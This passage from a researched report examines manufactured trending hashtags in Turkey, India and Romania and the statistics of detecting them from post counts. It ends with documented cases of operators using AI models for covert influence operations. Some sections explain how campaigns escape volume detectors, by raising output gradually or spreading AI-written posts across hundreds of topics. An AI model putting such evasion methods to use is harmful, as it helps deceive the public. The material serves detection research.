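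Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Of the 1,031 the team inspected, 486 had recent, original tweets and conversations with other users. The team suspected that the operators had gained partial control of most of them, and confirmed this with 13 owners. Some accounts supported the opposition in the tweets that stayed up and the government in the ones that were removed. A classifier that judges whole accounts would probably label many of them human, correctly, and miss the campaign.

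Anyone who collected a hashtag's tweets later would find mainly those posted by other users after it trended. In September 2018, a campaign of this kind put #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians, get out") on the trending list, where it drew a large and mostly hostile reaction. Several academic studies then attributed the hashtag to the public, and one explained it as a response to fears of a new wave of migration.

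Twitter's own figures would also have misled investigators, because searching them for suspiciously high volume would have turned up more genuine trends than fake ones. The median published volume was 18,000 tweets for fake trends and 27,000 for the others, possibly because Twitter left out suspicious accounts when calculating it. These figures cover only trends above 10,000 tweets, since Twitter published no volume below that.

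The campaigns continued after the team reported them to Twitter in 2019 and 2020. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, extended the data to 2022 and found 212,000 accounts and 29,000 fake trends. Twitter had removed accounts in bulk several times, but the operators replaced them quickly. In February 2023, about 200 accounts posted a Turkish phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter", and it trended first in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

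### What a place on the trending list adds

A hashtag usually trends because something has happened, such as a football match or a minister's resignation, and people would tweet about it even without a trending list. Comparing tweets before and after a hashtag trends would therefore mix the effect of the list with the effect of the event.

Schlessinger and colleagues avoided this by studying hashtags that organisers had invented. They used 418 July 2019 hashtags from Elmas and colleagues' Turkish data and the 75 hashtags from the WhatsApp campaigns in India. These hashtags had no prominent outside event behind them, so a rise in tweets when they trended was unlikely to be a response to news. The researchers left out the tweets that the organisers had used to start the trend. For the remaining users, they assumed that anyone following an account that had already posted the hashtag had seen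 it there, and that everyone else had found it on the trending list.

They then counted tweets in five-minute intervals and fitted the model

$$\text{expected new tweets} = e^{\,a_h + bT + cm + dTm + gF}$$

Here $T$ is 1 while the hashtag is trending and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the time. $F$ counts tweets by users who could have seen the hashtag from someone they followed. The terms in $m$ account for growth over time, and $a_h$, which has its own value for each hashtag $h$, accounts for some hashtags being more popular than others throughout. The effect of trending is $b$, and since it stands in an exponent, the percentage increase is $100(e^{b} - 1)$. For Turkey $b$ was 0.823, an increase of 128 per cent. For India it was 0.506, an increase of 66 per cent.

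Trending added 60 to 130 per cent more new tweets within five minutes, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute, because few people had been tweeting the hashtags on their own initiative. For #ModiMeinHaiDum, one extra tweet a minute during its eight hours on the list would come to 480, about 1 per cent of that day's 46,000 tweets, and the effect faded well before the eight hours were over. Most of a manufactured trend's volume comes from the organisers, their followers and those followers' followers.

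The estimate could be too high or too low. Twitter also recommended posts from strangers, so some users whom the team credited to the trending list may have seen the hashtag elsewhere. An official BJP account with 17.4 million followers used some of the Indian hashtags, and the team assumed that all of those followers had seen its posts. The estimate therefore leaves out any followers who found the hashtags through the trending list. The team thinks the true effect is larger than its estimate but still modest.

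The trending list did bring in different users, who were less active and followed fewer accounts than others who posted the hashtag. In India, about 40 per cent of their followers first saw the hashtag through them, compared with about 20 per cent for users who had seen it from someone they followed. Schlessinger and colleagues measured only tweets, so they cannot tell how many people read a hashtag without posting it, or whether it changed anyone's opinion.

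### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election raises the question of whether manufactured popularity can win votes. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had almost no support in the polls a few weeks before the first round on 24 November. He won that round, and the Constitutional Court then annulled the election. His campaign relied mainly on TikTok, where a hashtag's popularity usually means the number of views of the videos that carry it, rather than the number of videos. One video can collect a million views, and TikTok's recommendation software strongly influences how many people see it.

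Four days after the first round, Romania's security council met to consider confidential notes from several agencies. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) gives most of the poll figures and the start of the campaign's surge, and the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* gives the timing of the hashtag views:

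| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October to 5 November | Polls put Georgescu below 1 per cent |
| 11 November | A network of accounts supporting him becomes fully active |
| 15 to 20 November | Polls put him sixth, on 6.2 per cent |
| 20 to 21 November | Polls put him on 10.6 per cent |
| 24 November | He wins the first round with 22.94 per cent |
| After 25 November | Views of his campaign's hashtags surge to hundreds of millions |
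| 2 December | The Constitutional Court confirms the result |
| 4 December | The president declassifies the notes |
| 6 December | The court annuls the election |

Strong evidence shows that people organised and paid for Georgescu's promotion. The Intelligence Service described a Telegram channel that told supporters which hashtags and videos to post and how to get round TikTok's checks. TikTok confirmed that one user had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts that promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The ministry found that an online marketplace had paid influencers to describe the ideal president under #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"), and that other accounts had then named Georgescu in the comments. Most of the influencers did not know which candidate they were helping.

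The evidence of fake accounts is weaker. The Intelligence Service reported a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote, including 797 older ones that had done very little until then. No two accounts shared an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The service took this as a sign that the organisers were hiding a common source, but 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have had different addresses. TikTok examined 1,183 accounts that used #CG11 in every video and found that 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. It linked most of the others to real people who supported him voluntarily, much like the volunteers in the Indian WhatsApp groups.

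The two agencies also disagreed. The ministry had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, although its own note describes the paid influencers. It said the large surge in views came after the vote. *Undermining democracy* (2024), by BROD, a research group that studies disinformation in Bulgaria and Romania, reports a peak of 100 million views for the main campaign hashtag in late November. A count of views for the whole month could have made it look as if TikTok had predicted the winner, but many of the viewers were probably curious about a man who had just won. Scott Brown's tweets in Massachusetts had created the same false impression in 2010.

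TikTok removed or blocked 63.8 million fake likes and removed 13.3 million fake followers in Romania from September to December 2024, according to company figures summarised by VSquare, an investigative journalism site. These totals are for the whole country, so they do not show how much of the fake activity helped Georgescu. In December TikTok removed three covert networks aimed at Romania, and only one of them mainly supported him.

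The Polish think tank OSW reports in *Romania* (2024) that the court accused Georgescu of using non-transparent digital technologies and artificial intelligence in breach of the election code, and also cited unequal opportunities for the candidates and opaque funding. Neither note describes posts written by AI or accounts run by it, so Romania is a well-documented case of covert paid promotion but not of an AI-driven influence campaign.

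None of this shows that anyone falsified votes. The court confirmed the result on 2 December after a recount, according to International IDEA's *Romania* (2024), but reversed its decision four days later, when Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round. It based the reversal on the fairness of the campaign, so it did not need to show how many votes the promotion had won. The reversal is controversial, and *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls it extreme and deeply concerning in a democracy.

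The Intelligence Service wrote that the campaign had ensured Georgescu's victory. The timing fits, because his poll ratings rose from below 1 per cent to 10.6 per cent during the promotion. But his result was 12 points higher than the last of these polls. Late deciders, supporters the pollsters had missed and the TikTok campaign itself could all have contributed to that gap. The repeat election in May 2025 could not settle the matter, since the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. To estimate how many votes the campaign won, investigators would have to compare people who saw the videos with similar people who did not, and neither note includes that comparison.

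## What post counts alone can and cannot detect

In India, Turkey and Romania, organisers inflated the numbers attached to a name or a slogan. Although manipulation can distort counts, a distorted count is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. An investigator therefore may not be able to identify campaigns from a table of daily hashtag volumes without also reading posts or examining accounts.

A debate or a resignation can also multiply the posts on a subject within an hour without any fake accounts, so an investigator who sees only the total cannot tell whether a campaign caused the increase.

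An investigator who compares hashtag counts with votes or polls can also mistake unrepresentative users for an influence campaign. In Germany in 2009, a detector that looked for gaps between counts and votes would have flagged the Pirate Party as the most suspicious, although the most likely explanation is that its voters were keen Twitter users.

The argument also assumes that every campaign visibly changes some count. Whether a campaign does so depends on how many posts it makes and how many topics it spreads them over.

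### A threshold detector

The simplest detector compares a topic's volume with its own past. Let $\mu$ be the topic's average daily volume, $\sigma$ the standard deviation (a measure of how much the volume usually varies from day to day) and $c$ today's volume. The detector calculates

$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and raises an alarm when $z$ is greater than a chosen threshold, $k$.

If daily volumes followed a bell curve, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations above the mean would flag 5 per cent of ordinary days, and a threshold of 3 would flag about one day in 740. With a higher threshold, larger campaigns also go undetected. A campaign must add $k + 1.28$ standard deviations, where $k$ is the threshold, to have a 90 per cent chance of being flagged. For a hashtag with an average of 2,000 posts a day and a standard deviation of 500, that is about 1,460 extra posts at the lower threshold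 and 2,140 at the higher one.

Post volumes do not follow a bell curve, because news causes much larger jumps than day-to-day variation does. In Bessi and Ferrara's data on the 2016 US election, humans posted 5,000 to 10,000 tweets an hour in quiet weeks. If that range covers two standard deviations on either side of the average, traffic after the televised debates was at least 42 standard deviations above average. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging a debate would also fail to flag almost any campaign.

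New hashtags are also hard to judge because they have no past counts to compare with. Hardly anyone used #ModiMeinHaiDum before the organisers launched it. A detector that skipped new hashtags would miss most campaigns of this type, but flagging every new hashtag that grew quickly would also catch the ones people invent after an earthquake.

Operators can also evade a detector that regularly updates its baseline by raising their output gradually. Suppose the detector recalculates $\mu$ every week, and a campaign raises its output by 400 posts a day each week. Each weekly increase is only 0.8 standard deviations, so it would rarely cross a threshold of 3. After twelve weeks the campaign would be making 4,800 posts a day, and the detector would count them as part of the topic's usual volume.

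### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that a detector overcomes these problems well enough to catch 90 per cent of manipulated hashtags, and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of organic ones. An investigator runs it on 10,000 hashtags. The share of alarms that are correct, the detector's precision, depends on the base rate, which is the share of the hashtags that are manipulated in the first place:

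| Manipulated hashtags | Organic hashtags | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 100) | 9,900 | 90 | 495 | 15 |
| 2,000 (1 in 5) | 8,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82 |
| 5,000 (half) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. When manipulation is rare, there are so many organic hashtags that 5 per cent of them outnumber the manipulated ones. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share of manipulated hashtags that the detector catches and $f$ for its false-positive rate,

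$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by $s/f$, which is 18 in this example. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent. With the same starting odds, the detector could flag no more than 0.9 per cent of organic hashtags if half its alarms are to be right, and no more than 0.1 per cent if nine in ten are to be right.

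An alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time can still help an investigator decide where to look. Checking the 585 flagged hashtags instead of all 10,000 would find 90 of the 100 manipulated ones. But anyone who publicly accused the people behind a flagged hashtag would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

Real base rates vary widely. In the summer of 2019, nearly half of the trends in Turkey's daily top five were fake, so about 94 per cent of the alarms from a detector with the error rates above would have been correct. In other countries, nearly all its alarms might have been false. Nobody can look up the base rate in advance, because finding it requires the investigation that the detector is supposed to replace.

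Even the Turkish figure is optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that a count could catch 90 per cent of the fake trends, which typically had lower published volumes than genuine ones.

### A campaign spread over many topics

A campaign that makes 5,000 posts a day can put them all on one hashtag or spread them across many. If a hashtag averages 2,000 posts a day with a standard deviation of 500, putting them all there raises the day's count to about 7,000, which is 10 standard deviations above the average and above any reasonable threshold.

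If the same campaign spreads its posts over 500 such topics, it adds ten to each, which raises the expected count from 2,000 to 2,010, or by 0.02 standard deviations. With a threshold that flags 5 per cent of ordinary days, an investigator watching all 500 topics would expect 25 alarms a day without the campaign and 26 with it.

The investigator might add the 500 counts, so that random variation partly cancels out. If the topics vary independently, the total has an average of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 11,200, so the campaign's 5,000 posts are 0.45 standard deviations above normal. A campaign that would be 10 standard deviations above normal on one topic is $10/\sqrt{n}$ above normal in the total for $n$ topics. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, adding the counts would reveal the campaign if it used up to 11 topics, while watching each topic separately would reveal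 it only if it used up to three.

But political topics do not vary independently, because the same news increases posting on many of them at once. If the correlation between any two topics were only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total would be about 80,000, and the campaign would raise the total by 0.06 standard deviations. The investigator would also need to know which 500 topics to add up.

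Averaging over many days doesn't solve the problem either. It reduces random variation, and if topics were independent, the campaign would be detectable in the total after about 45 days. But the campaign raises volume by only half a per cent, and public interest in a subject easily drifts by more than that in six weeks.

Post counts are most likely to reveal a campaign that is trying to create a visible trend, because it has to concentrate its posts. Ten posts on a topic will not put it on the trending list or make a candidate look popular. A campaign that wants to reach people in replies and side conversations can spread its posts across many topics. Writing ten plausible posts a day on each of 500 subjects would once have required a large staff, but a language model can do it quickly and cheaply.

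### The popularity and influence scores as detectors

The two scores from the 2019 Indian study add up the uses of a candidate's hashtags, with the influence score subtracting the unfavourable ones. Suppose a candidate has ten hashtags, six favourable and four unfavourable, and that each has an average of 2,000 uses a day and an independent standard deviation of 500. The candidate's popularity score is normally 20,000 and the influence score 4,000, and both have a standard deviation of about 1,580. A campaign of 5,000 friendly posts a day would then change them as follows:

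| | No campaign | All posts on one favourable hashtag | Posts spread over 500 topics, including the ten hashtags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of one favourable hashtag | 2,000 | 7,000 | 2,010 |
| Standard deviations above normal | 0 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Popularity score | 20,000 | 25,000 | 20,100 |
| Standard deviations above normal | 0 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| Influence score | 4,000 | 9,000 | 4,020 |
| Standard deviations above normal | 0 | 3.2 | 0.01 |

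The concentrated campaign more than doubles the influence score, but it is harder to detect in either score than in the hashtag's own count, because the scores also include the random variation of nine other hashtags. A threshold of 3 would almost always detect the campaign in the hashtag's count, but only about 56 per cent of the time in the scores.

When the campaign spreads its posts, the influence score barely moves, partly because it wrongly counts some of them against the candidate. Forty of the campaign's hundred posts on these hashtags appear under unfavourable ones, perhaps as pro-candidate replies to critics.

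The influence score can also miss two large campaigns that cancel each other out. If supporters add 5,000 favourable uses and opponents add 5,000 unfavourable ones, the influence score stays at 4,000, although the popularity score rises by 10,000. Something similar could have happened during Modi's visit to Tamil Nadu, when both sides inflated their hashtags.

Neither score separates manipulated posts from organic ones any better than a raw count does, and the same base-rate arithmetic applies to an alarm based on either score.

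### Tweets about voting in the 2018 US midterms

Deb, Luceri and colleagues, in *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*, tested whether tweet counts could expose election fraud or voter suppression. On 6 November 2018, the day of the US midterm elections, they collected 249,106 tweets with #ivoted, which people use to say they have voted. They took users' home states from their profiles and removed accounts that Botometer scored as likely bots, which left 62,306 users.

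For each state, they subtracted its share of the country's votes from its share of the #ivoted tweets, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of all 50 differences. They treated a result of 2 or above, or −2 or below, as an anomaly. If a state had far more #ivoted tweets than its vote total implied, something might have kept votes there out of the count.

Three states stood out, and the team then repeated the calculation in other ways. The table gives each state's distance from the average in standard deviations:

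| Tweets counted | New York | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| #ivoted, election day | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| #ivoted without retweets | 6.3 | not given | 0.4 |
| General election terms, election day | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| General election terms, 6 October to 19 November | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Texas was an anomaly only when the researchers counted retweets. Whether to include retweets is a routine decision in cleaning data, and a researcher who tried only one option could have reported suspicious voting in Texas or found nothing unusual there.

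The last two rows make suppression an unlikely explanation. The general terms were words such as "midterm" and "elections", which people use whether or not they have voted, and the same states stood out for six weeks. This suggests people there simply tweeted more about the election. The researchers also read the tweets from New York and found a few individual complaints, but no sign of organised fraud or suppression.

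Deb and colleagues propose several other explanations. Twitter overrepresents people in dense urban areas and people on the left. Their software labelled 73 per cent of users liberal, while a Gallup survey found that 45 per cent of Americans leaned Democratic and 38 per cent Republican. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in New York and Beto O'Rourke in Texas had large followings. Twitter and Instagram had themselves promoted #ivoted to encourage voting. The team could assign a state to fewer than half of the accounts that used the hashtag. They could not measure how much each factor contributed.

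Bots were not the cause. The results hardly changed when the team put the suspected bots back in, and all three states had a below-average share of them.

The team's measure of anomalies probably also played a part, because it is more likely to flag large states. A state with 10 per cent of the votes and 12 per cent of the tweets has a gap of two points, while one with 0.2 per cent of the votes and 0.4 per cent of the tweets has a gap of 0.2 points, even though its share of tweets is double its share of votes. New York, California and Texas are among the four most populous states. The measure also makes the close match in the other 47 states less impressive, because both shares mostly follow population.

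The study shows how easily a post count can produce a false alarm, but not how often it would catch real manipulation, because the researchers had no confirmed case to test it on.

### Paid trends on Twitter

Measuring how many campaigns a detector catches requires cases in which the answer is known. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media*, found a supply of them in advertising. Twitter sold at most one place a day on its US trending list and labelled it as promoted. The researchers recorded 75 promoted hashtags between January and April 2013 and compared them with 852 organic ones that trended in the first half of March. They retrieved the tweets from a random 10 per cent sample of Twitter's public traffic:

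| | Promoted | Organic |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tweets | 2,385 | 3,692 |
| Standard deviation | 6,138 | 9,720 |
| Retweets (%) | 42 | 33 |
| Replies (%) | 7.5 | 20 |

The promoted hashtags had fewer tweets on average, but both groups varied so widely that the number of tweets is a poor guide to which group a hashtag belongs to. The researchers also found similar curves of tweets over time in both groups, although one might expect an advertisement to cause a sudden burst and grassroots interest to build gradually. The share of replies differed much more, but measuring it requires the posts as well as the count.

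Varol and colleagues therefore built a classifier that uses 487 features of the tweets and the accounts behind them, including the number of tweets. To score a new hashtag, it tracks each feature over time and finds the five labelled hashtags with the most similar curves, stretching or compressing the time axis so that a fast rise can match a slow one. The score is higher when more of those five were promoted.

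When a hashtag began to trend, the classifier scored a promoted hashtag above an organic one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It had little data at that point, because only about 15 per cent of a promoted hashtag's tweets came before it trended. Once the hashtag had been trending for some time, the classifier ranked the promoted one higher about 95 per cent of the time. The number of tweets was among the ten most useful features by then, but not at the start. Tweet volume also caused mistakes, since many of the misclassified hashtags had volume curves typical of the other group.

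The 95 per cent figure does not take the base rate into account. For the later stage, the paper names 12 organic hashtags that the classifier wrongly flagged and 16 promoted ones that it missed. If those lists are complete, it caught 79 per cent of the promoted hashtags with a false-positive rate of 1.4 per cent, and 83 per cent of the hashtags it flagged were promoted. But the promoted hashtags came from four months and the organic ones from 15 days. Twitter could have promoted at most 15 hashtags in those 15 days, and the classifier would have caught about 12 of them. With the 12 false alarms, about 50 per cent of the hashtags it flagged would have been promoted.

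Whether some results count as false alarms depends on what the classifier is meant to find. #madmen and #watchsuitstonight were labelled organic because nobody had paid Twitter to promote them, although television and radio ads had promoted them. The researchers saw these cases as a success for the classifier, which had detected promotion that the labels missed. For an investigator looking for covert campaigns, they would still be false alarms, because the programmes were advertised openly.

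The study's positive examples were paid promotions, so its results may not carry over to covert campaigns. Twitter put each promoted hashtag at the top of the trending list, which affected who saw it and how they responded. Advertisers also had no reason to disguise their campaigns, whereas the organisers in India asked volunteers to reword the prepared tweets. Varol and colleagues describe the paid trends as a stand-in for campaigns that hide their promotion, and present the work as a first step.

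### Russian accounts at realistic base rates

In *Framing Influence*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Maryland, Feehan (2026) calculated precision using 3,168 real accounts that Twitter had attributed to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that covertly posed as ordinary Americans online. The comparison group was 11,641 US accounts belonging to politicians, politically engaged users and randomly chosen users.

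Feehan's detector used the wording of tweets instead of post counts. He trained it to tell American politicians, engaged users and random users apart by their moral, emotional and partisan language, and it classified them correctly about 78 per cent of the time. He then scored every account by how much it sounded like a politician or an engaged user, and set thresholds that would catch 70 to 90 per cent of the Russian accounts. Those thresholds also flagged nearly all the politicians and engaged users, and more than 70 per cent of the random users.

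Feehan did not know what share of Twitter accounts were Russian, so he tested assumed shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent. Precision was below 1 per cent in every case. A second score, based on resemblance to random users, did about as badly.

The low base rate is only part of the reason. A detector that flags the same proportion of Russian and American accounts has a precision equal to the base rate, so if 1 per cent of accounts are Russian, 1 per cent of its flags will be correct. A precision below that is worse than picking accounts at random. This reflects a flaw in the particular detector, which had learned to recognise types of American rather than Russians, more than a limit of detection in general.

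Even a much better detector, one that caught 90 per cent of Russian accounts and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of American ones, would have a precision of only about 2, 8 and 15 per cent at Feehan's three base rates. Feehan recommends using such scores, together with evidence of coordination, to decide which accounts to investigate, and never removing an account because of its score alone.

### Who can still obtain counts

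Counts have become easier to obtain than the posts needed to check them. X's *Post Counts* documentation describes a service that gives the number of posts matching a search, by the minute, hour or day, without the posts themselves. Any developer can request counts for the last seven days, and paying customers can go back to 2006. The service doesn't apply all the filtering that X applies to search results, so a count may not match the number of posts a search finds.

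X used to sell access in flat monthly plans of $200 and $5,000. It replaced them with charges for each use in April 2026, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, although commercial users still need a more expensive Enterprise contract. X charges half a cent for a recent count, one cent for a full-archive count, half a cent for each post and one cent for each user profile.

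At these prices, an investigator could get a hashtag's daily volume for a year for about 12 cents. Reading the 46,000 tweets from the first day of #ModiMeinHaiDum would cost $230, and looking up the people who wrote them would cost extra. Collecting Bessi and Ferrara's 20.7 million tweets would cost about $103,500. It would also take seven months, because X limits customers without an Enterprise contract to three million posts a month.

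Releasebot's *X Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements to developers, reports that X has recently added counts to its trend data as well. Since 19 November, developers have been able to see the number of posts in the past 24 hours, including reposts, for each trend with at least 1,000. Since 30 November, they have also been able to pay for an alert when a new trend containing a chosen word appears in a chosen place. These services would help an investigator notice a concentrated campaign early, but not one that adds ten posts to each of 500 topics.

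Other platforms offer less. In 2024, a year after Twitter ended free access for academics, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta and TikTok now run their own research services, which accept only approved applicants.

Counts from these services can be badly incomplete. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit that recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed test accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts through the research services. Meta's service left out 49.35 per cent of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable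 within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high.

These gaps especially hinder the search for covert campaigns. A network of small new accounts could fall below Meta's follower limit and never be counted. TikTok's removals would delete part of the evidence, as the Turkish operators did by deleting their own tweets. The services also omit the platforms' labels on AI-generated content.

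The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to open public data to researchers, and regulators had designated about 25 such platforms by September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). In July 2025, the European Commission announced rules that also let qualified researchers apply for platforms' internal data, which outsiders cannot collect themselves (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

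In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, including €40 million for failures in giving researchers access to data. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has since promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster handling of their applications, and an end to the contract terms that forbid them to collect public posts with their own software. A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

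X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow. The fine is still in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the legal effort to overturn it. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised researchers "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much. They want the auditor to compare what X gives researchers with what its users see.

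## Documented AI-driven campaigns and the traces they left

Most published accounts of AI-driven campaigns come from the companies whose models or platforms the operators used. An early exception is *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), in which the academics Yang and Menczer described the fox8 botnet. They identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT, but did not identify the people behind them. The accounts posted mainly about cryptocurrency, used stolen photographs, replied to and reposted one another, and promoted suspicious websites, one of which gave the botnet its name.

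ChatGPT sometimes declined a request with a sentence that included "as an AI language model", and the operators carelessly let the accounts tweet these refusals. Yang and Menczer found the accounts by searching Twitter for the phrase and checking the results by hand. A count of posts would probably have missed the botnet, because so many people were already tweeting about cryptocurrency. But operators can evade a search for the phrase by filtering it out with one line of code.

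### Operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes influence operations that the company found among users of its Claude models and shut down. Anthropic rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider distribution and exposure. Anthropic did not measure hashtag volume, so the last column below is an estimate based on where and how the operators posted.

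| Operator and target | What Claude did | Scale | Reach | Likely effect on hashtag counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, Kenya | Wrote tweets for the government and against the opposition | Batches of 50 tweets | One | Small, but concentrated on a few hashtags |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, Malaysia | Built software to run fake accounts and profile voters | About 1,000 X accounts | Two | Little if the accounts mainly added views |
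| LKM Company, a French advertising agency, six continents | Wrote and rewrote news articles | About 70 websites, 8,913 articles, over 320 X accounts | Two | Little in any one country |
| People linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group, Iranians at home and abroad | Impersonated an activist and wrote propaganda | Over 500 channels searched for targets | Two | None from private chats |
| One operator, rural Bangladesh | Invented news stories for videos | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three | Little |
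| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions, Iran and abroad | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and messages | Over 100 channels | Three | Little on X, perhaps more on Iranian apps |
| One Russian-speaking operator, Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily broadcasts | Four | None from radio |
| Four people supplying Russian state media, several regions | Translated and edited news | One matched Telegram post had about 2,000 views | Not rated | Little |

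The Kenyan campaign most resembles the Indian ones. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments. Many of them praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used #PowerReliefKE and #PoweringTheNewKenya. At 50 tweets a batch, the operator would need 20 batches to reach 1,000 posts, the minimum at which X shows developers a trend's volume, and 100 batches to reach the 5,000 tweets at which most of the Indian hashtags began to trend. Anthropic found that the tweets never spread beyond the fake accounts and some local influencers.

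Someone already watching #PowerReliefKE might have noticed the campaign, but the hashtag count would not have shown who was behind it. The operator's template is better evidence of that, because the same person used it word for word to advertise retail brands, in one case adding a link to every fifth post.

The Malaysian platform inflated view counts. Customers could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. Hashtag counts measure posts, so these views would not change them. The accounts could also post, and if 1,000 of them each wrote five tweets a day with the same hashtag, the jump would be obvious. But the company had built a system to target voters in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies separately, and those 5,000 tweets, divided equally, would come to about 23 a day per constituency.

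LKM's network took different political positions in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. It covered so many subjects that one of its major interests, the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, was hard to see in the totals. Only 318 of its 8,913 articles concerned Congo. Its timing was much more revealing, with its websites publishing almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes on 11 September 2025. LKM had registered the websites within ten weeks of one another, hosted them together, and created most of its commenting accounts in June and July 2025.

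The highest-rated operation in the table worked mainly through a radio station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Its Russian-speaking operator told Claude to insert pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into news that appeared to come from local journalists. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in 38 African countries that found that radio was the most widely used news source. Where radio is so widely used, a campaign can reach much of the public without posting on social media.

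Iranian state-aligned operators ran hashtag campaigns disguised as the work of ordinary citizens, but they spread much of their material on the Iranian apps Eitaa, Bale and Rubika. Researchers who collected posts only from X would have missed that material.

### Fake journalists and institutes

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has found campaigns that depended even less on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one from Russia that the company calls "Dark Clark" and one from Iran that it calls "Bogus Bylines".

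Dark Clark's operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, to a lesser extent, to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research. Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the operators impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

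Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and that OpenAI usually did not see them creating campaign material with it. The exceptions, according to Antoniuk, included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

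The operators' reports to their superior are weak evidence of success because the operators had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The fact-checks and denials are stronger evidence. A hashtag count would have been of little use, because any surge in posts would have come after a story broke, from people reacting to it, and would have looked like the response to any other scandal.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to online publications. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches and help with reports on their own work. They also used it to write English and Persian comments for social media, which drew few likes, views or replies. A hashtag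 count could have picked up only these comments, not the articles.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a front called the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. An article about Germany called the "Ampelkoalition" (traffic light coalition) the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. A German or English writer would hardly have used that word.

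The institute's posts typically had few views, although Telegram channels linked to the campaign had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated its reach at the lower end of Category Three. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank. However, Fortune (2026) found that one of its listed authors had not known it was using her name, and that two other listed experts had died before it was founded.

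### Accounts run by AI agents

In the cases above, people chose the topics and used AI for labour. Agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of tasks on their own, can take over more of the work.

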